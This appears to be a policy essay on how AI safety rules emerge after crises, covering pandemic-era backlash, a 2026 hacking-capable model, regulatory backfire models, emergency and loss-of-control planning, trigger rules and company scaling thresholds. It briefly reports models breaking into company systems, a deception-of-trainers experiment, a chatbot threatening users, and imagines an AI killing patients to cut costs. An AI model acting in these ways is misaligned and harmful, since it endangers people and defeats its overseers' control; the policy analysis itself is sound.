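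The first disappointment was that Congress did not provide the $88 billion over five years that President Biden requested in March 2022 to prepare for future pandemics. That December it passed a smaller package of reforms, which created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. The Trump administration left the office largely unstaffed in 2025, and that August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. The most widely used COVID-19 vaccines in the United States use mRNA technology.

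By September 2021, at least 26 states had also passed laws that permanently weakened health officials' powers. Ohio's legislature overrode the governor's veto to give itself the power to cancel health orders. Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them.

Policy on risky pathogen research, by contrast, slowly became stricter. The Biden administration published tighter rules in May 2024, so Leicht's complaint in early 2025 that the government had taken no reasonable measures against laboratory leaks was too strong. The rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump paused federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make pathogens more infectious or deadly, and ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 rules. The pause came more than five years after the pandemic began, and the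 theory that the virus came from a laboratory, which scientists still disagree about, helped bring it about.

Much of the pandemic backlash was against business closures, mask rules and vaccine mandates, which affected nearly everyone and split opinion along party lines. Most AI safety rules would fall on a few large companies, so they should provoke less anger. An emergency shutdown of a popular model might provoke more. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 to comply with a government order, users lost access overnight. More people will depend on such systems each year, and a long shutdown that later seemed unnecessary could lead Congress to restrict the government's power to order another.

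Disasters can also use up the money that reform would need. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Defocusing Disasters?*, model climate disasters that make people value climate policy more but also destroy output and force governments to pay for rebuilding. These losses and rebuilding costs can slow policy down. They should matter less for AI, because safety testing costs a government far less than cutting a country's emissions. An AI crisis that caused a recession might still make safety legislation harder to pass, since American states adopted fewer AI laws when unemployment or inflation was rising.

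### Rules that fit only the last danger

A shock can produce rules quickly but leave safety policy worse than it could have been. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an August 2026 interview, Leicht said the US approach to reviewing new models focused too heavily on hacking because Mythos happened to be good at it. Giving defenders early access to such a model makes sense because they can fix flaws in their software before attackers find them. Early access wouldn't work the same way for a model that could design new pathogens, since nobody could develop and stockpile vaccines against all of them in advance.

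Leicht attributed the administration's sudden intervention partly to officials having built up little expertise, which left them with no mild measures ready when the danger finally alarmed them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) similarly described the government as reaching for "ever more drastic levers of state power". Still, a narrow rule can be better than none. Hacking was the most immediate danger in 2026, and the companies' December commitments on monitoring and outside audits could also help with other risks.

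Hasty rules that restrict only released AI systems can also lead companies to keep their most capable models out of public view and use them internally. Thieves could still steal those models, or developers could lose control of them. The model that hacked Hugging Face had not been released. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can build up a lead if its rivals see its progress only after a delay. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint breaks down once the delay is long enough. A rule that encouraged secrecy could therefore make a voluntary slowdown harder to sustain.

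Public attention may make rules less precise. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that once voters care about AI, politicians attach it to causes they already have, such as opposition to large corporations. Policy then depends more on the national mood than on the risks. Leicht's example is the broad coalition that defeated proposals to block state AI laws. Its members did not agree on what Congress should do instead. Many safety advocates reply that AI companies will defeat any strong rule unless voters are paying attention. Leicht calls this a rational reaction where the industry refuses to compromise.

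### How a weak rule can reduce safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a safety rule could make AI less safe. In the paper's model, one company creates a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. Both can spend money on safety, and customers pay more for a safer product.

Let x be the level of safety when the creator finishes its work, and y the final level after the second company, the deployer, has added to it. Suppose sales bring in y, which the two companies split equally. The creator's safety work costs x² and the deployer's costs (y − x)². Their choices are then as follows:

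| Rule | Creator's safety level | Final safety level | Creator's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Minimum of 0.40 for the deployer only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Minimum of 0.30 for the creator and 0.60 for the deployer | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Without a rule, the creator does some of the safety work because it shares in the extra sales. Once the law requires the deployer to reach 0.40, the creator can stop and leave all the work to the deployer. The deployer then does just enough to comply, and the product ends up less safe than without a rule. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 for the deployer alone has this effect. A minimum above 0.50 cannot make the product less safe, because it is higher than the level the companies would have reached by themselves.

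Suitable legal minimums for both companies' safety work make the product safer and raise both profits. Each company wants the other to do more safety work but cannot trust it to do so unless the law requires it. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

Nobody has shown that an actual AI law has backfired this way. The model also assumes that customers notice safety and pay for it, which is doubtful when the risk is a rare disaster. If they didn't, the creator might do little safety work even without a rule, so a weak rule would have less of it to undermine.

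Lawmakers responding to an accident may be especially likely to write this kind of rule, because the company whose product hurt someone is the most obvious target. The EU's AI Act, which did not follow an accident, is currently nearly the reverse of the arrangement that backfires in the model. Its duties for creators of general-purpose models have taken effect, but most of its rules for high-risk uses have not.

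## How should safety advocates prepare for a policy window?

Safety advocates can prepare for a crisis, try to persuade people without waiting for one, or seek rules that take effect automatically as AI improves. These approaches are compatible, but they compete for the same people and money. Their supporters also disagree about how much to rely on a crisis.

### Preparing for a crisis

Legislators in a hurry tend to use whatever someone has already written. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm gives three American examples. A three-page proposal that the Treasury drafted months before the 2008 financial collapse became the basis of the bank rescue. Surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support formed the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. A cybersecurity commission published more than 80 recommendations nine months before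 the SolarWinds hack of US government agencies came to light in 2020, and Congress drew on those recommendations for a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents.

These are famous laws, so they can't show how often a ready proposal goes unused. All three also came from people inside government, and outside advocates have a harder task. gabsherm suggests advocates get to know congressional staff years in advance and circulate proposals short enough to serve as a starting point for negotiation. A ready proposal can still be a bad one, as critics of the PATRIOT Act would point out.

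For international agreements, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend treaties with a fixed core and optional parts. Governments would settle the main obligations and definitions in advance, then add whichever optional parts fitted the crisis. Their model is the Montreal Protocol's draft amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate. American officials had it ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. No disaster prompted that agreement, so the example shows that drafts help once governments are willing to act, whatever their reason.

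Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to give AI safety institutes a formal, funded role in emergencies. Emergency powers would start automatically under preset conditions. Officials could then demand data from companies or temporarily restrict an AI system, subject to court review. Developers would build in a kill switch, which stops or pauses a whole system, and a circuit breaker, which interrupts a model when it begins to produce something dangerous, such as the missing step in making a chemical weapon.

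Their other recommendations concern communication. Allied governments would jointly investigate an incident and announce its cause, and officials would rehearse their response. Diplomats would keep private channels open between rival governments, as the United States and China have since agreed to do. These steps could supply an institution and a ready solution, two of the conditions that accompanied past agreements, but they can't make governments' interests align.

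A crisis plan also needs a way to decide when a crisis has begun. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold for when people's failure to constrain an autonomous AI system should set off an emergency response. It recommends a shared definition of loss of control, regular drills at AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and possibly compulsory incident reports. The White House demanded incident reports in October 2026 but did not define an incident, which left part of this gap open.

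Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Early detection therefore matters as much as a shutdown tool. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. Level 1 covers warning signs that researchers have seen only in controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems already in use. The break-ins of 2026 would be hard to place on this scale, because they began as tests but reached real companies' systems.

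China has gone further than most countries in writing down plans for AI emergencies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese standards committee issued a guide in September 2025 to emergencies involving generative AI, and Chinese authorities classify AI security incidents alongside natural disasters.

Contributors to AI safety forums have concentrated on how people notice and interpret warnings. They worry that test results that grow gradually more alarming will never feel like an emergency, so some want the safety institutes to publish one prominent joint report every six months. Experiments by Rachit Dubey and colleagues offer some support, since people took climate change more seriously when they saw whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw a gradual rise in temperature.

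The forum proposals also treat the first two or three days after an incident as decisive, because early news coverage can settle whether people blame one faulty product or the way companies develop AI. Advocates would prepare in advance an explanation, a list of trusted experts and a specific request to lawmakers. Even with this preparation, AI companies hold the best evidence of a warning and may lose the most by publishing it. People may also depend on the system too much by the time a warning comes to accept switching it off.

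In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose preparing on a much larger scale by building an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt frontier AI development worldwide, before there is any agreement to use it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default. Even people who doubt the extinction argument might want the option to halt development. But governments would have to monitor advanced chips and accept inspection to build the switch, so much of the political difficulty would come before the crisis instead of after it.

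### Persuading people without a crisis

Other campaigners object to pinning hopes on a warning shot. They argue that it is wrong for people trying to prevent disasters to wish for one, even a small one, and that an event persuades only people who already have a way to make sense of it.

Suppose an AI system running intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. As in Leicht's example of a cyberattack, people might not learn of AI's role until much later. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and their lawyers would have reasons to suggest other causes.

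On this view, a warning works when people recognise it quickly, already believe that such an event would show AI to be dangerous, and know what to do next. ChatGPT was such a warning for one campaigner, who knew the research on whether machines could master human language, saw at once what a talking computer implied, and left another career within months. Many safety researchers had expected evidence of a model deceiving its trainers to be a decisive warning, but when an Anthropic experiment produced something close to it, experts argued over what it meant and the opportunity to act on it passed.

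The record of past disasters supports this argument only in part. People didn't need to understand chemistry to be alarmed by the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937. Prior understanding matters most when the cause is hard to see, as is likely with many AI incidents. Scott Bessent's concern about payment systems also suggests that a few well-informed officials may matter more than a well-informed public.

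People who favour crisis planning reply that they can prepare for a policy window without hoping for harm, since an election, a resignation or a new model can also open one. Supporters of steady persuasion accept this, but say the daily work is nearly the same either way, because nobody can use a window without allies and a public that understands the issue.

The two strategies differ in some ways. Advocates who expect a window would hold back some proposals and avoid claims that sound extreme today but might seem reasonable after an accident. They would spend more time building relationships with officials and less demanding immediate change. If no window came, much of that restraint would have been wasted. Advocates who pushed for everything at once might win more small changes but have less credibility left when a larger one became possible.

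### Trigger rules and the example of bank supervision

A trigger rule could make a crisis unnecessary, because it ties a required action to a measurement. Suppose a law said that any model able to break into a standard test network without help must pass an outside review before release. Capability gains would then trigger reviews predictably, even if nobody had been hurt. A threshold also turns a gradual trend into a yes-or-no event, much like the frozen lake in the climate experiments.

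American bank supervision has worked this way since a 1991 law sorted banks into five categories by how much capital they hold. An undercapitalised bank must limit its growth and submit a plan for raising money. Once its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets or less, regulators generally have 90 days to take it over or justify another course. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators had let many insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, which made the eventual losses larger. Congress wrote the 1991 rules to reduce that discretion.

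The bank rules also show how a trigger can fail. Capital figures often fall only after a bank is in trouble. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before the run on its deposits in March 2023. Congress also adopted the rules after a costly crisis, so a trigger rule that could prevent the next crisis may still need an earlier one to become law.

### How company thresholds worked in 2026

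AI companies already have their own thresholds. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" risk levels and Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". When a model reaches one of these levels, the company is supposed to add safeguards or hold the model back.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how such a system can loosen. The first version, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the protections each one required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

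Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses influence. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do by itself from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers saw this as a broken commitment, and that some now give no weight to any company's safety promises.

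A lone pause might achieve little, as Tan's model of an AI race suggests. But a promise that can be dropped under competitive pressure is of little use in an industry where competition is the main reason to cut corners. Mengesha had already noted that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without them.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research got its first serious test in autumn 2026. AI could meet it by, for example, doubling the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years did before. If more computing power and better algorithms normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9).

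In August, Anthropic reported that the speed-up was below a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then examined the unpublished evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's July models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR's reviewers calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concluded from METR's public findings that it had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

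On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, in a filing for its planned stock market listing. It based the decision on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. This counters the common suspicion that a company will always wait for overwhelming evidence before admitting it has crossed its own threshold. However, the declaration was fairly easy for Anthropic to make, because its old promise to pause no longer applied. Its plans for this point include keeping detailed logs of its AI development, searching them for threats and carrying out ambitious security research.

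Anthropic did slow down soon afterwards. On 30 November it said it had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work and that Dario Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". The company's leaders seem to have chosen the delay, rather than a threshold triggering it automatically. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a company enforcing its own standard.

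AI companies write their own thresholds, measure their models against them and choose what happens next, whereas a bank cannot define its own capital ratio. Outsiders also have trouble checking the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, to keep it from competitors. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, but they can change a plan if they publish their reasons within 30 days.

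Mengesha proposes that a public authority collect advance plans from AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies for what each would do in particular emergencies. Those that failed to act could forfeit a bond. The proposal relies partly on experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know the exact threshold for avoiding it. A clear threshold could therefore help rival companies act together, even if scientists disagreed about where it should be.

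### Can a demand for evidence cause delay?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for better evidence before regulating AI can prevent that evidence from ever appearing. Opponents of early rules often say that governments should wait. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that AI rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

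Companies have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. Microsoft, for example, never published a full report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure, and a good record can mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

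Casper and colleagues argue that whether weak evidence justifies delay depends on the type of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, such as by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. Weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing information. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025 and the United States only one.

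The same distinction helps with choosing a trigger. The amount of computing power used in training is a crude guide to danger, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. A badly placed computing threshold causes some unnecessary paperwork if crossing it only means registering a model, but it does far more harm if crossing it means a ban. Advocates could therefore start with a simple threshold for disclosure and use what they learn to design stricter triggers.

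Critics fear that reporting requirements will lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers. That is a little too optimistic, because agencies and advocates can push for more rules whatever the reports contain. Researchers such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can meaningfully estimate the probability of unprecedented AI disasters, but this is a stronger argument against bans than against incident reports.

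### What is preparation worth?

A simple calculation shows when preparing for a window pays off. Let *w* be the chance that a window opens, *r* the chance that a ready proposal then passes, and *u* the chance that an unready one does. If nothing can pass without a window, preparation raises the chance of success by

gain = *w* × (*r* − *u*)

Suppose *w* is 50%, *r* is 30% and *u* is 5%. The chance of success is then 15% with preparation and 2.5% without it, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

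| Change | Gain from preparation |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 points |
| Chance of a window falls to 20% | 5 points |
| Chance of a window rises to 80% | 20 points |
| Ready proposals pass 15% of the time | 5 points |
| Ready proposals pass 50% of the time | 22.5 points |
| Unready proposals never pass | 15 points |
| Unready proposals pass 20% of the time | 5 points |

With these starting values, raising the chance of a window by ten points adds 2.5 points to the gain, while raising a ready proposal's chance of passing by ten points adds 5. Advocates can do little to make a window more likely without causing or exaggerating a crisis, so they have good reason to work on the proposal's chance of passing. If there were two independent windows, each equally likely, and the same proposal could be used in both, the gain would rise to about 23 points.

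Nobody has measured these numbers for AI. The difference between *r* and *u* is easy to overestimate, because people tend to finish drafting the proposals that already have support. A proposal that passes can also do harm. If three in ten proposals that passed did as much damage as the others did good, the net benefit of preparation would fall from 12.5 points to 5.

Steady persuasion can help a rule pass with or without a policy window. Suppose a window has a 50% chance of opening, and persuasion raises the chance of passing a rule from zero to 4% without a window and raises a ready proposal's chance from 30% to 40% within one. The first effect adds 2 percentage points to the overall chance of passage, and the second adds 5. Most of the benefit of persuasion could therefore come during a crisis, even for campaigners who dislike planning for one.

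A trigger rule would matter most if it acted automatically. Suppose a trigger law had a 10% chance of passing and AI had a 90% chance of crossing its threshold. If crossing the threshold put the safety rule into force, the law would raise the chance of success from 15% to 90%, so trying to pass it would add 10% × 75 = 7.5 percentage points. If crossing the threshold only forced a vote, which a ready proposal would win 30% of the time, the law would raise the chance from 15% to 27%, and trying to pass it would add 1.2 points. Legislators are probably more willing to schedule a vote than to bind themselves in advance. But Congress did bind bank regulators after the savings and loan crisis, so an automatic trigger may be one of the better proposals to have ready when a window opens.
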